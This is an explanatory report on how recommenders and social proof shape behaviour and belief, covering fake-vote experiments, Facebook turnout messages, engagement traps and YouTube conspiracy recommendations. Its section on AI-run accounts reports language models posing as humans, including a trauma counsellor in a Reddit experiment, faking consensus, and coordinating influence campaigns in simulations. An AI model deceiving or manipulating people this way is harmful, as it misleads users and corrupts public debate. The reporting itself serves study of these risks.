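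*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* examines whether a good song that has fallen behind can recover, which depends on how people follow the crowd. Suppose 60% of the people who judge for themselves prefer the better of two songs, but it is behind. If everyone else chooses in proportion to current popularity, the better song's share will climb back to 60%. If everyone else chooses the leading song, the better song gets only the 60% of independent listeners who prefer it, and it never catches up if the followers make up more than a sixth of the audience. A feed that shows only the leading items makes this kind of permanent error more likely, because users can't choose items they never see.

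### First votes and displayed ratings

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested the effect of fake votes on a real news site similar to Reddit, and published the results in *Science* in 2013. Over five months they studied 101,281 comments and gave some of them, chosen at random, one fake vote up or down. MIT News reports that a fake upvote made the next person to see the comment 32% more likely to upvote it, and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average.

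Fake downvotes had no lasting effect. They attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting an injustice, and the two cancelled out. Duncan Watts, who was not involved in the study, suggested that this would be less surprising if the site's users were generous with upvotes anyway. In similar experiments by other researchers on Reddit, early downvotes did lower final scores, so users can't be relied on to correct them.

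The same kinds of people voted a comment up more often after it received a fake vote, so at least part of the effect came from a change in how they judged the comment. The fake vote could also have raised the score by attracting different voters, but the researchers found little evidence that it attracted people who were more positive in general. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that they could check this because they observed the same users many times.

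The effect appeared for stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those about economics, information technology or general news. The experiment did not establish why. Voting on a comment is also very different from voting in an election, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about the political issue under discussion.

Recommenders also display predicted ratings. A film site may show each user how many stars that user is likely to give a film, based on the ratings of people with similar tastes. In *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley and colleagues, 2003), researchers altered some of these predictions on the film site MovieLens. Users tended to rate films closer to the number on the screen, whether or not it was accurate. But they could tell that the predictions were being manipulated.

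These findings are compatible because a user may not notice that the prediction for one film is too high, but may notice after thirty films that the system has become worse at predicting their taste. A company would probably lose its users' trust if it falsified every rating, but it could more easily get away with falsifying one occasionally.

Displayed predictions also distort the data that a recommender learns from. Suppose a user would have given a film three stars, but sees a predicted rating of four and gives it three and a half. The system then records an error of half a star when the true error was a whole star. It looks more accurate than it is because its prediction influenced the user's rating.

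### Friends' faces and voter turnout

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes a far larger experiment on social proof, which ran on Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. The experiment had three groups of adult American users. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote, with a button marked "I Voted", a count of the users who had clicked it and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,044 saw the same message without the pictures of friends, and 613,096 saw no message.

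The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with their friends' faces than among people who saw it without the faces or saw no message. Turnout in those last two groups was the same, so the count of strangers who had voted made no measurable difference, although the estimate is imprecise enough that the count might have had an effect of up to half a point.

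Friends' faces had a larger effect on clicking the "I Voted" button than on voting, raising the share of users who clicked from 17.96% to 20.04%. People may have cared about looking like voters, since their friends could see the click. But clicking also takes much less effort than going to a polling station.

Bond and colleagues estimate that the message also raised turnout among the close friends of people who received it. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and found broadly similar effects (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017).

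| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rise in turnout, percentage points | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Rise for each close friend who got the message, percentage points | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Estimated extra votes from people who got the message | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Estimated extra votes from their close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |

The 2012 estimate of the direct effect covers people who may not have opened Facebook that day, which partly explains why it is smaller. It is also less certain, because the raw difference of 0.17 points could have been due to chance and became statistically significant only after Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010.

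In 2012 the researchers also distinguished between the message at the top of the page and ordinary posts in the feed reporting that a friend had voted. The message affected the close friends of those who saw it, but the posts had no detectable effect on close friends, perhaps because one more item about the election makes little difference in a feed already full of them.

Facebook's message was accurate but selective, since it showed friends who had voted and never mentioned those who had not. Most people would approve of this use, but the same tool could favour one party. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000. With an effect of 0.39 percentage points, showing friends' faces to 138,000 supporters of one candidate, and not to the other candidate's supporters, would directly produce that many votes. Nobody has shown that Facebook did this.

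### How a minority can look like a majority

Users form an impression of what most people think from the posts that reach them, and some people's posts reach far more users than others'. Let p be the share of people who hold a view, and let m be the number of times more often a typical user sees a post from one of them than a post from someone else. The view's share of what the user sees is

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

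If 5% of users hold a view, it appears to have majority support once each of them gets, on average, more than 19 times as much exposure as each other user. Several smaller advantages can multiply to reach that level. Suppose that the people who hold the view have four times as many followers as other users and post five times as often. They then get 20 times as much exposure, and their view makes up 51% of what users see. If the recommender is also twice as likely to show their posts, the multiple rises to 40 and the share to 68%.

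*The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks* (2016), by Kristina Lerman, Xiaoran Yan and Xin-Zeng Wu, describes how something rare in a network as a whole can be common among most people's connections, because the best-connected people have it. In a network of political blogs, the researchers found that a trait belonging to 20% of the blogs could be the majority trait among the connections of 60% to 70% of all the blogs. They assigned the trait themselves and did not measure what the bloggers believed.

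Differences in how much people post can be even larger. The Pew Research Center found that 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of all tweets about national politics from American adults between mid-2018 and mid-2019. A user who estimated public opinion from those tweets would mostly be learning the views of a tenth of Twitter's users, and only a minority of the population used Twitter.

People don't seem to correct for this. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (2025), Angela Lee and colleagues asked people what proportion of Reddit's users had posted severely toxic comments. The average answer was 43%, while the true figure was about 3%. Feeds may not be the only cause, because people overestimate the size of many small groups in surveys, including groups they rarely encounter online.

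Making a minority look like the majority might also lead the real majority to speak up less. In 1974 the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a "spiral of silence", in which people who think they are outnumbered stop expressing their views and so look even more outnumbered. In the film example, if half of the 950 other commenters kept quiet, the share calling for withdrawal would rise from 5% to 9.5% without anyone changing their mind. The evidence suggests that the effect is weak. In 2018 Jörg Matthes and colleagues combined 66 studies and found a correlation of only about 0.1 between thinking that others agree and being willing to speak.

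### The fear of missing out

The fear of missing out is unease that others are having experiences or getting information that one is missing. It comes from the social pressure in social proof, and it concerns the consequences of being absent more than those of disagreeing. Someone may watch a video that doesn't interest them because everyone will be talking about it tomorrow.

Several common features of apps can create this unease. Friend-activity notices report that particular people have posted, commented or joined. Trending labels show that many people are paying attention to a subject at once. Countdowns add a deadline, as do stories that vanish after 24 hours, so someone who doesn't look in time can't catch up later. Streaks count how many days in a row a user has done something. On Snapchat, two friends share a streak, and either can end it by missing a day, so a user who takes a break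 lets the friend down. A streak in an app that people use alone may also bring them back, but because they don't want to lose their progress rather than because they fear missing what others have.

Notifications may relieve unease as well as create it. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Nicholas Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to different notification schedules for two weeks. People who got their notifications in three batches a day felt calmer and more in control of their phones than those who got them as usual. Those who got none felt more anxious and had more fear of missing out. They had apparently relied on notifications for reassurance that nothing important was happening, though they might have stopped needing it if the study had lasted longer.

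### Paying for everyone to leave

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked whether people use social media partly because they would dislike being the only one who didn't. Their study, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, involved more than 1,000 American college students. The main results come from 371 students who used TikTok and 235 who used Instagram.

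The researchers first asked how much money each student would need to give up the platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. A computer would later draw an offer at random, and students who had asked for less would receive the full offer, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. The students then considered a month in which the researchers had asked all participating students at their university to leave in return for payment. Finally, they considered whether to keep things as they were or have all participating students leave, including themselves.

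| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if the others have also been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The same students who wanted $55 to stay off TikTok would have paid an average of $24 for nobody to have it. The results for Instagram were less clear. The average user would have paid a little for nobody to have it, but the median user valued its existence at $10.

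Bursztyn and colleagues explain the apparent contradiction by comparing three situations: a campus without the platform, using the platform when others do, and not using it when others do. A student who decides alone compares the last two, and will stay as long as using the platform is better. A student who decides for everyone compares using the platform with a campus without it. If using the platform is worse than a campus without it, but not using it when others do is even worse, the student uses the platform and wishes it did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

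For the average TikTok user, U was −$24 and U − N was $55, so N was −$79. Being the only person off TikTok would have been much worse than being on it, though both were worse than being on a campus where nobody used it. Economists usually assume that N is zero, so from the $55 alone they would have concluded that TikTok made these students better off.

A collective trap is hard to leave even by agreement. The average student still wanted $39 to leave TikTok when the others had been asked to leave too, so an agreement without payments or enforcement would probably break down. Each student would prefer that everyone left but would be tempted to return, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If students only needed to coordinate, like drivers choosing which side of the road to use, nobody would want to go back once everyone had switched.

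The trap also gives companies an unusual incentive, because they can attract users either by raising U (making the app better) or by lowering N (making it worse to be off the app). Suppose TikTok introduced a feature that lowered N by another $10 without changing U. The average user would then need $65 to leave instead of $55, so the app would be more valuable by the usual measures, even though the feature had only made non-users worse off.

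*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students said they would pay to remove TikTok simply because they disapproved of technology companies or of people staring at phones. It repeated the study with map apps and found that users placed a large positive value on the apps' existence. Among users who would prefer a platform not to exist, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave the fear of missing out as their main reason for still using it.

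The mass departure never happened, because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, and the researchers didn't come close. On average, the students had put the chance at about 45%, so most probably took the question seriously, but they were still valuing something they had never experienced. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to take part. Those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would rather live in a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in finding that people want this.

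Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that feeds and notifications may be designed to increase the fear of missing out. Their experiment measured how bad it is to be absent from the apps, but it did not vary any of the apps' features, so it does not show how much any notice or label contributes to that.

### How a recommender could find these cues

A recommender doesn't need a concept of fear to discover that fear brings people back. Suppose an app tries out three notifications and records how many users open it within the next two hours:

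| Notification | Users who open the app |
|---|---|
| You have new posts | 4.0% |
| Maya and three other friends commented | 4.6% |
| Maya's story disappears in two hours | 5.0% |

A system trained to maximise visits will come to favour notifications about disappearing stories. It needs only a record of which notification it sent each user and whether they came back. By the standard formula used earlier, about 6,700 users per notification are enough to distinguish a 5.0% return rate from 4.0%. The system can then learn which users respond most to which friends' names, and it may end up sending the most countdown notifications to the people who worry most about being left out.

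The record doesn't show why a user came back. Someone who opens the app because she is fond of Maya counts the same as someone who opens it out of dread. To tell them apart, the company would have to ask users, for instance in a survey after the visit, and then reward the system based on their answers.

This requires no planning, because the result arrives within hours. Reinforcement learning, which Facebook has used for notifications, could also learn to hold back a cue today so that the user doesn't grow tired of it. Looking further ahead can also benefit the user. Analysts at Meta reported in 2022 that when Facebook sent some people far fewer notifications, they visited less at first, but after a year they were using the app more than before and were more satisfied with it. A company that had stopped the test after two weeks would have gone back to sending more notifications.

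The notification example is hypothetical, and platforms rarely publish tests of their notifications. But companies run such tests routinely, and the experiments above show that friends' names and early votes affect behaviour, so it would be surprising if none had found similar cues. There is no public evidence about how much of the fear of missing out comes from cues that a system learned to use, from features that designers chose, or from friends being on the platform.

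### AI-run accounts that imitate a consensus

Fake accounts used to be fairly easy to recognise because many of them posted the same text. A language model can give each account its own style, opinions and history, and can have the accounts reply to one another. Outsiders can therefore fake a consensus much more easily than before. For this to work, the accounts need to agree with each other, unlike accounts that try to confuse people with conflicting stories.

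People have already tried to use AI to fake signs of popularity. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts linked to a marketing company in the Philippines, which had used ChatGPT to write large numbers of short TikTok and Facebook comments supporting President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Another operation, probably based in China, generated comments criticising a Taiwanese video game, then an article about the supposed backlash. But Ben Nimmo, who investigated these operations for OpenAI, told the American broadcaster NPR that they did not generally get more engagement because of AI.

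A secret experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich suggests that AI-run accounts can escape notice if their comments are well written. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts pretended to be people with relevant experience, such as a trauma counsellor. According to the researchers' draft paper, no user raised concerns that the comments might be AI-generated. The forum's members learned the truth only after the researchers told the moderators. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. The accounts tried to persuade people individually, so the experiment doesn't show what a group of accounts posing as a majority would achieve.

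In a laboratory experiment reported in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2025), Tianqi Song and colleagues had people discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several. The content of the conversation was the same, but people who heard it from several agents felt more social pressure and moved further towards the agents' position. Participants knew they were talking to machines. Accounts that passed for human might have a larger effect, though people can leave a comment section more easily than an experiment.

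In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues predict that one operator will soon be able to run thousands of AI accounts that join online communities, remember earlier conversations and adjust their messages to the reactions they get. They warn that these accounts could create a "synthetic consensus". The paper argues from what current technology makes possible and doesn't report an observed case of such a swarm changing public opinion.

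The best evidence that AI agents could coordinate without detailed human instructions comes from simulations. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), by Gian Marco Orlando, Luca Luceri and colleagues, describes an artificial social network in which some agents ran an influence campaign and the rest behaved like ordinary users. When the campaigning agents knew who their teammates were, they began to repeat each other's messages and promote each other's posts. They coordinated almost as well as agents that discussed their strategy and voted on it. The ordinary users were also language models, so the simulation shows how the campaigners behaved but not whether they would have convinced real people.

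Muchnik, Aral and Taylor showed that people respond to a single fake vote, which gives some reason to expect them to respond to a hundred fake commenters. No published field experiment has tested this with AI-run accounts. Researchers have seen such accounts coordinate autonomously only in simulations, and have not measured how this coordination affects real users' beliefs.

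## Feeding users conspiracy theories

Signs of popularity can promote any kind of content, but what conspiracy theories say may also help to keep people on a platform. In *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) looked for videos that broadly met four conditions: they explained events as secret plots by powerful forces, contradicted the scientific consensus, relied on supposedly privileged information instead of evidence, and made claims that nothing could disprove.

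Feeding users conspiracy theories means recommending them in growing amounts to people who are likely to accept them. For example, a recommender might show one flat-earth video to a user who likes documentaries about space, then three the next day because the user watched the first to the end, and ten the day after. It doesn't need data on the user's beliefs, because finishing the first video is a good enough sign that the user is receptive. A platform that merely leaves a flat-earth video online isn't feeding it to users, and neither is a search engine that returns the video to someone who typed "proof the earth is flat".

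In practice, it is hard to tell whether a recommender is pushing conspiracy theories on users or giving them what they want, because a feed always responds to what people do. The important question is whether users end up with more conspiracy material than they would have found on their own.

### Why conspiracy theories might hold an audience

Faddoul and colleagues think conspiracy theories get more engagement than average because they are novel and provocative. If so, even a recommender that optimises only for the next click would favour them. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's product chief, denied that extreme content was more engaging, while Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg has said that it is.

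Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found that low-credibility accounts on YouTube got about 11 times as many interactions per post as credible accounts with audiences of the same size. The ratio was about 10 on X, 4 on Instagram and 2 on TikTok. These figures cover misinformation of all kinds, not just conspiracy theories. They don't explain why the posts did well, since a post can get more interactions because the recommender showed it to more people.

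Conspiracy theories often come in long series. *YouNICon* (2023), a dataset of YouTube channels that have produced conspiracy content, lists 596,967 videos from 1,912 channels, or about 312 per channel, though many of the videos may be about other things. A short-sighted recommender can exploit a series one video at a time, because each video a user finishes raises the predicted interest in the next. A planning recommender could also credit the first video with all the hours of viewing that might follow, which would further favor showing it.

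Belonging to a community gives people a reason to return that doesn't depend on any particular video. Faddoul and colleagues describe videos about prophecies that rally viewers around an "us vs. them" story, much as cults do. A recommender that counts only the next click gains nothing from building such a community. But a company can train a short-sighted system to predict whether a user will join a group, as a proxy for members' later visits. The system then favours the groups people join most readily, without estimating anyone's loyalty.

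Many conspiracy theories can also absorb evidence against them. Suppose a viewer gives odds of 1 to 1 that a government is hiding something. If an official denial is half as likely when there is a secret as when there isn't, hearing one should cut the odds to 1 to 2. But a viewer who expects conspirators to deny everything may think a denial is equally likely either way, and then the odds stay at 1 to 1. If the viewer thinks guilty governments are more likely to issue denials, the odds go up. A short-sighted recommender benefits because this viewer keeps clicking after a debunking that would have ended an ordinary rumour. Only a recommender that plans ahead could favour the theory in advance because its audience will last.

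According to Democracy Chronicles, Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who worked on YouTube's recommender in 2010, said that YouTube was trying to keep viewers on the site for as long as possible, and that this made videos about a flat earth, or about vaccines and autism, more likely to appear. He hypothesizes that a video accusing the rest of the media of lying gives viewers a reason to abandon other sources, and that they then spend some of the freed time on YouTube.

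Suppose a conspiracy video holds a viewer for nine minutes, while a comedy clip would hold them for ten, but the video also leads the viewer to spend five minutes a day on YouTube that they would have spent on television news. A short-sighted recommender would pick the clip, while one that plans ahead would pick the conspiracy video, losing one minute today to gain five on every later day. Long A/B tests could select for the same behavior in a recommender that doesn't plan.

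A short-sighted recommender might also learn to favour these videos if people who distrust the media already watch more YouTube, because their viewing would then dominate its training data. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) found that the heaviest viewers of "alternative" political channels watched a median of 29 hours of YouTube a week. The median for all participants was 0.2 hours, so a typical heavy viewer watched as much as 145 typical participants. Good personalisation would limit this effect by keeping the heavy viewers' tastes out of other people's recommendations.

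To confirm Chaslot's hypothesis, researchers would have to show that a video lowered people's trust in other media and that those people then spent more time on YouTube. None of the audits and viewing studies described here tested this.

### YouTube before and after 2019

Chaslot's early evidence was informal. In 2017 he compared YouTube's recommendations with search results for the same queries. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Youtube and alternative facts* (2017) repeats his finding that 70% of the videos YouTube recommended after a video about climate change called climate change a hoax.

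He then helped Faddoul and other colleagues compile a much longer record. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and collected the first 20 videos that YouTube recommended after it. They analysed more than 8 million recommendations. A classifier used each video's text and comments to estimate whether it was conspiratorial, and frequent use of the word "they" in the comments was one of the clearest signs.

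In late 2018, conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of these recommendations. On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline content", and by early June the share had briefly fallen to 3%. In December, YouTube claimed that the time people spent on such videos because of its recommendations had fallen by 70%. Faddoul and colleagues found a smaller improvement when they gave more weight to recommendations that followed popular videos. By that measure, conspiracy recommendations had rebounded since May and were only 40% less common than when YouTube announced the changes.

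YouTube seems to have acted on particular subjects and channels. Its announcement had mentioned flat-earth videos, miracle cures and false claims about 9/11, and the researchers saw few of these recommended. They saw no recommendations for conspiracy videos about the new coronavirus, although YouTube hosted many. They still found plenty about aliens, prophecies and QAnon, a theory based on coded messages from an anonymous poster who claimed access to US government secrets. Ten channels that had supplied over 20% of conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 supplied less than 0.5% afterwards. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%.

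Viewers' demand for conspiracy videos is unlikely to have fallen by two-thirds in a few months, so the fall in 2019 is good evidence that the amount of conspiracy material also depended on YouTube's choices. However, the researchers collected recommendations without logging in, so they saw what YouTube would show a viewer with no history. They found that one conspiracy video tended to lead to another, but they couldn't see whether a susceptible person's recommendations became more conspiratorial over several weeks.

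### Facebook's test accounts and groups

In 2019, Facebook's own researchers tracked new accounts over time in a test called "Carol's Journey to QAnon". The accounts followed a few mainstream conservative pages, such as those of Fox News and Donald Trump. VICE's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon* reports that Facebook recommended polarising pages within a day, conspiracy content within two days, and QAnon in less than a week.

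This is close to the definition of conspiracy feeding, since nobody had searched for QAnon. But the researcher behind Carol engaged with what Facebook suggested, according to CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation*. The test therefore shows how quickly Facebook could lead a very compliant user to conspiracy theories, but not how many real users it led to them.

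In an earlier internal study of real users, Facebook researcher Monica Lee found in 2016 that the company's recommendation tools were responsible for 64% of all the times people joined extremist groups. Most of these joins came from two features, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover", according to Counter Extremism Project's *Facebook Blocks Measures Aimed At Curbing Presence Of Extremist Groups* (2020).

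The 64% figure would be more informative with a comparison. If the same tools also accounted for 64% of the times people joined gardening groups, Facebook was promoting groups in general rather than favouring extremist ones. Some of the new members would have found the extremist groups anyway, but it's hard to believe that all of them would have. The figure is still the best evidence here that recommendations brought people to extremist communities.

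Users also did much of the recruiting. One QAnon supporter sent more than 377,000 group invitations in under five months, or roughly 2,500 a day. Before the 2020 election, Facebook limited each user to 100 invitations a day. It later removed the limit because groups were growing more slowly, according to an internal report quoted by VICE. Removing the limit is a real-world example of selection among versions, and Facebook did it even though its staff knew that mass invitations had helped QAnon.

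The Carol test and the report on group invitations come from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to regulators and journalists in 2021. According to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*, Zuckerberg has objected that critics cherry-picked them. The *Wall Street Journal* had already published the 64% figure in May 2020. Facebook responded that it was "not the same company" as in 2016, in a statement quoted by The Next Web. But its assurances have not always been accurate. In January 2021 Facebook said it was not recommending political groups. The Markup (2021), which was monitoring the recommendations that more than 1,900 users received, found that 12 of the 100 groups Facebook had recommended most in December were political.

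### Who watches extremist channels

From July to December 2020, Chen and colleagues used a browser extension to record which YouTube videos 1,181 Americans watched, what YouTube recommended alongside each video and which page had led them there. They studied two kinds of political channel. "Alternative" channels, of which Joe Rogan's was the most prominent, present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. "Extremist" channels included that of David Duke, a former leader of the Ku Klux Klan. Neither category is specific to conspiracy channels, but their audiences probably overlap.

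| | Alternative | Extremist | Mainstream news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who watched any | 15% | 6% | 44% |
| Share of all videos watched | 3.0% | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Views from people subscribed to a channel of that kind | 93% | 85% | 62% |
| Views that began from a page outside YouTube | 52% | 47% | 42% |

Only 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones. These viewers had tended to express hostile views about women in a survey two years earlier. Chen and colleagues' statistical model predicts that someone with the lowest hostile sexism score would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week, and someone with the highest score for 383 minutes.

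The researchers looked for rabbit holes by counting how often someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel without subscribing to any channel of that kind. This happened in 0.01% of video visits and to 3% of participants. YouTube rarely introduced people to these channels in 2020, but when someone was already watching an alternative video, 48% of the recommendations were for alternative videos.

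### Real viewers compared with bots

Chen and colleagues couldn't say what their participants would have watched if they had left every choice to YouTube. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts to estimate this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos from it, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, with one taking the top recommendation, another a random one from the sidebar and the third a random one from the homepage.

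The accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The difference was small for centrist viewers but large for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found similar results when they scored channels on anti-establishment content, which is probably closer to conspiracy content than partisanship is. When an account switched from far-right to moderate videos, the far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90 videos.

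This is strong evidence that YouTube wasn't pushing passive viewers towards extremes in early 2023, but weaker evidence that recommendations didn't matter. Suppose a sidebar offers 20 videos, one of them about a conspiracy. An account that picks at random will watch conspiracy videos 5% of the time, while a person who always picks the conspiracy video will watch nothing else. In the experiment, this gap would count as the effect of the person's preferences. That is fair, but the person might never have found those videos without the sidebar.

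### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Later audits have mostly studied TikTok, which relies more heavily on its recommender than YouTube does. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna et al., 2026) ran 68 automated accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. Most took one side on the flat earth, vaccines, climate change or US politics. Each account spent a day searching for videos that suited it, then used TikTok's main feed for up to 15 days. A language model read each video's transcript and decided whether the account should skip the video or watch, like and bookmark it.

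For subjects that attract misinformation, such as vaccines, the feed moved away from the subject and towards cooking, a neutral interest for which the researchers had the accounts like videos too. An account that liked only flat-earth videos might have had a different feed. When TikTok did recommend videos on a disputed subject, they generally matched the account's own position. US politics did not fade in the same way, even though those accounts also liked cooking videos, which suggests that TikTok treats some subjects differently from others.

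*Amplifying Antisemitism*, a report by the research group ISD, had more worrying results. In September 2025, ISD created ten TikTok accounts that posed as British 15-year-olds. One account, which posed as a boy and had searched for terms such as "alpha male", got antisemitic conspiracy theories within an hour. Another, which had searched for left-wing causes such as climate protests, got videos about a "Zionist occupied government" within an hour and a half. The two accounts with no assigned interests got mostly lifestyle videos. Conspiracy theories made up only about 3% to 4% of the videos overall. Each interest was assigned to only one or two accounts, so chance may have had a large effect on what each account was shown.

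Users who don't show an interest in conspiracy theories rarely see them. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) cites an estimate that at least 0.1% of TikTok's videos contain conspiracy theories. At that rate, someone who watched 200 random videos a day would see one every five days on average. *Anti-establishment sentiment on TikTok* (2025) found hostility to the establishment in less than 1% of a sample from the main feed, but it was common in conspiracy videos, so people who look for those videos will see it regularly. This fits one premise of Chaslot's hypothesis, that conspiracy videos encourage distrust of established sources.

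Recent evidence about the other platforms is scarcer. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (2026) reports preliminary results from 100 automated accounts on YouTube. After the accounts had visited news articles elsewhere, YouTube's recommendations became slightly more similar to known false claims, but only when the browser allowed tracking. The increase was 0.0134 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and videos that debunk a claim may also count as similar to it. Sitra, a Finnish public fund, studied young people's feeds on TikTok, Instagram and X. It found relatively few clear cases of disinformation but a lot of opinion that was difficult to verify, according to Politis' *Study Finds TikTok, Instagram And X Push More Right-Wing Content*.

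Audits can also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier results were hard to reproduce and held only for a short time. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that YouTube has withdrawn the data access that made many older audits possible.

### Demand or recommendation?

Many researchers now think that user demand explains most viewing of extreme content. Most of this viewing comes from subscribers and people arriving from other sites, and real viewers choose more partisan videos than YouTube would recommend. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) describes an "amplification paradox", in which recommenders promote extreme content in audits but real users rarely watch it unless it suits their existing preferences. Closing one source of this content may not reduce viewing much. Hosseinmardi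 and colleagues cite a study in which users of Parler, a right-wing social network, replaced its conspiracy content with material from elsewhere after the site shut down.

Critics reply that researchers studied YouTube too late. Chen and colleagues collected their data in 2020 and Hosseinmardi's team ran its bots in 2023, after YouTube had cut its conspiracy recommendations. Both teams accept that their results may not apply to earlier years, and Faddoul's record supports the critics by showing that the system did change. But a study of more than 300,000 Americans, described in Techdirt's *The Whole YouTube Radicalizes People Story Doesn't Seem To Have Much Evidence* (2021), used viewing records from 2016 to 2019. Chen and colleagues say that a few people did most of the extreme viewing then too. Those records show what people watched but not what YouTube recommended to them, so they weaken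 the critics' reply without refuting it.

Critics also argue that averages can hide a susceptible minority. Suppose a recommender leads 990 people to watch one fewer conspiracy video each and ten people to watch 50 more each. The average falls by about half a video, even though ten people may have become obsessed. There is some evidence that recommendations vary in this way. According to Techyes' *YouTube's recommendations pushed election denial content to election deniers*, people who already doubted the result of the 2020 US election got more recommendations for videos about election fraud, though the number was low.

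Hosseinmardi and colleagues partly answer this argument, because they studied heavy viewers of far-right channels separately and found that recommendations moderated this group's viewing the most. But these viewers had already formed their tastes. The people most at risk from being fed conspiracy theories are those who would accept a theory but haven't yet come across it, and they are much harder to identify in advance.

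The large share of views from subscribers also doesn't rule out a major role for recommendations. If someone finds a channel through a recommendation, subscribes and then watches 99 more of its videos, the data will show 99% of their views of that channel as coming from a subscriber. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, users who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative accounts, which suggests that this can happen. Chen and colleagues' count of rabbit holes avoids this problem because it covers the first step, before a user subscribes. They found that step among only 3% of participants in about five months, but only 6% subscribed to any alternative channel. If even a modest share of these first encounters led to subscriptions, recommendations could have built a substantial part of the audience over several years.

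Demand explains what people have watched on YouTube since 2019 better than recommendations do, but it is unclear how much of that demand YouTube created earlier. The Facebook findings point more strongly to recommendations, at least for how people joined extremist groups in 2016. None of these studies measured whether anyone came to believe a conspiracy theory, though experiments with AI systems that argue people into or out of such beliefs have done so. A better test would follow new users from their first day on a platform, record whether a recommendation, a search or an outside link led to each subscription, and periodically ask them what they believed.

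## Flooding users with conflicting accounts

Flooding means supplying so many conflicting accounts that people either cannot pick out the reliable one or stop trying. Unlike a conspiracy theory, it doesn't give them an answer. After an explosion at a chemical factory, for example, a feed might mix the fire service's report with posts blaming a gas leak, sabotage, a drone and insurance fraud.

Unlike a single lie, flooding users with conflicting accounts can work even if nobody believes any of the false ones, because it only has to stop people from believing the true one. Its effect also differs from that of one-sided selection, like the feed of nine articles for a claim and one against it, which makes people too certain. *Tactics of Disinformation*, a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, groups flooding with astroturfing, or faking public support, although only astroturfing needs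 the accounts to agree.

### One reliable report among nine

Suppose a reader wants to know whether the smoke from the factory is toxic, and starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. A report that is right 90% of the time moves the odds by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9, which takes the reader to 90%. Now suppose the feed mixes that report with eight others that are right only half the time, and so tell the reader nothing. A reader who can't tell the reports apart and picks one at random will get a correct one with probability

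(0.9 + 8 × 0.5)/9 ≈ 0.54

That report moves the odds by only 0.54/0.46, or about 1.2. Far fewer than eight useless reports would still do a lot of damage:

| Useless reports added | Chance that a random report is right | Factor by which it moves the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 |
| 1 | 70% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 63% | 1.7 |
| 8 | 54% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 52% | 1.1 |

Reading all nine reports helps only a little. The majority is right 61% of the time. This happens when the reliable report and at least four of the other eight are right, or when the reliable report is wrong and at least five of the others are right. In about half of all cases the reports split five to four, which shifts the odds towards the majority's answer by a factor of only about 1.2.

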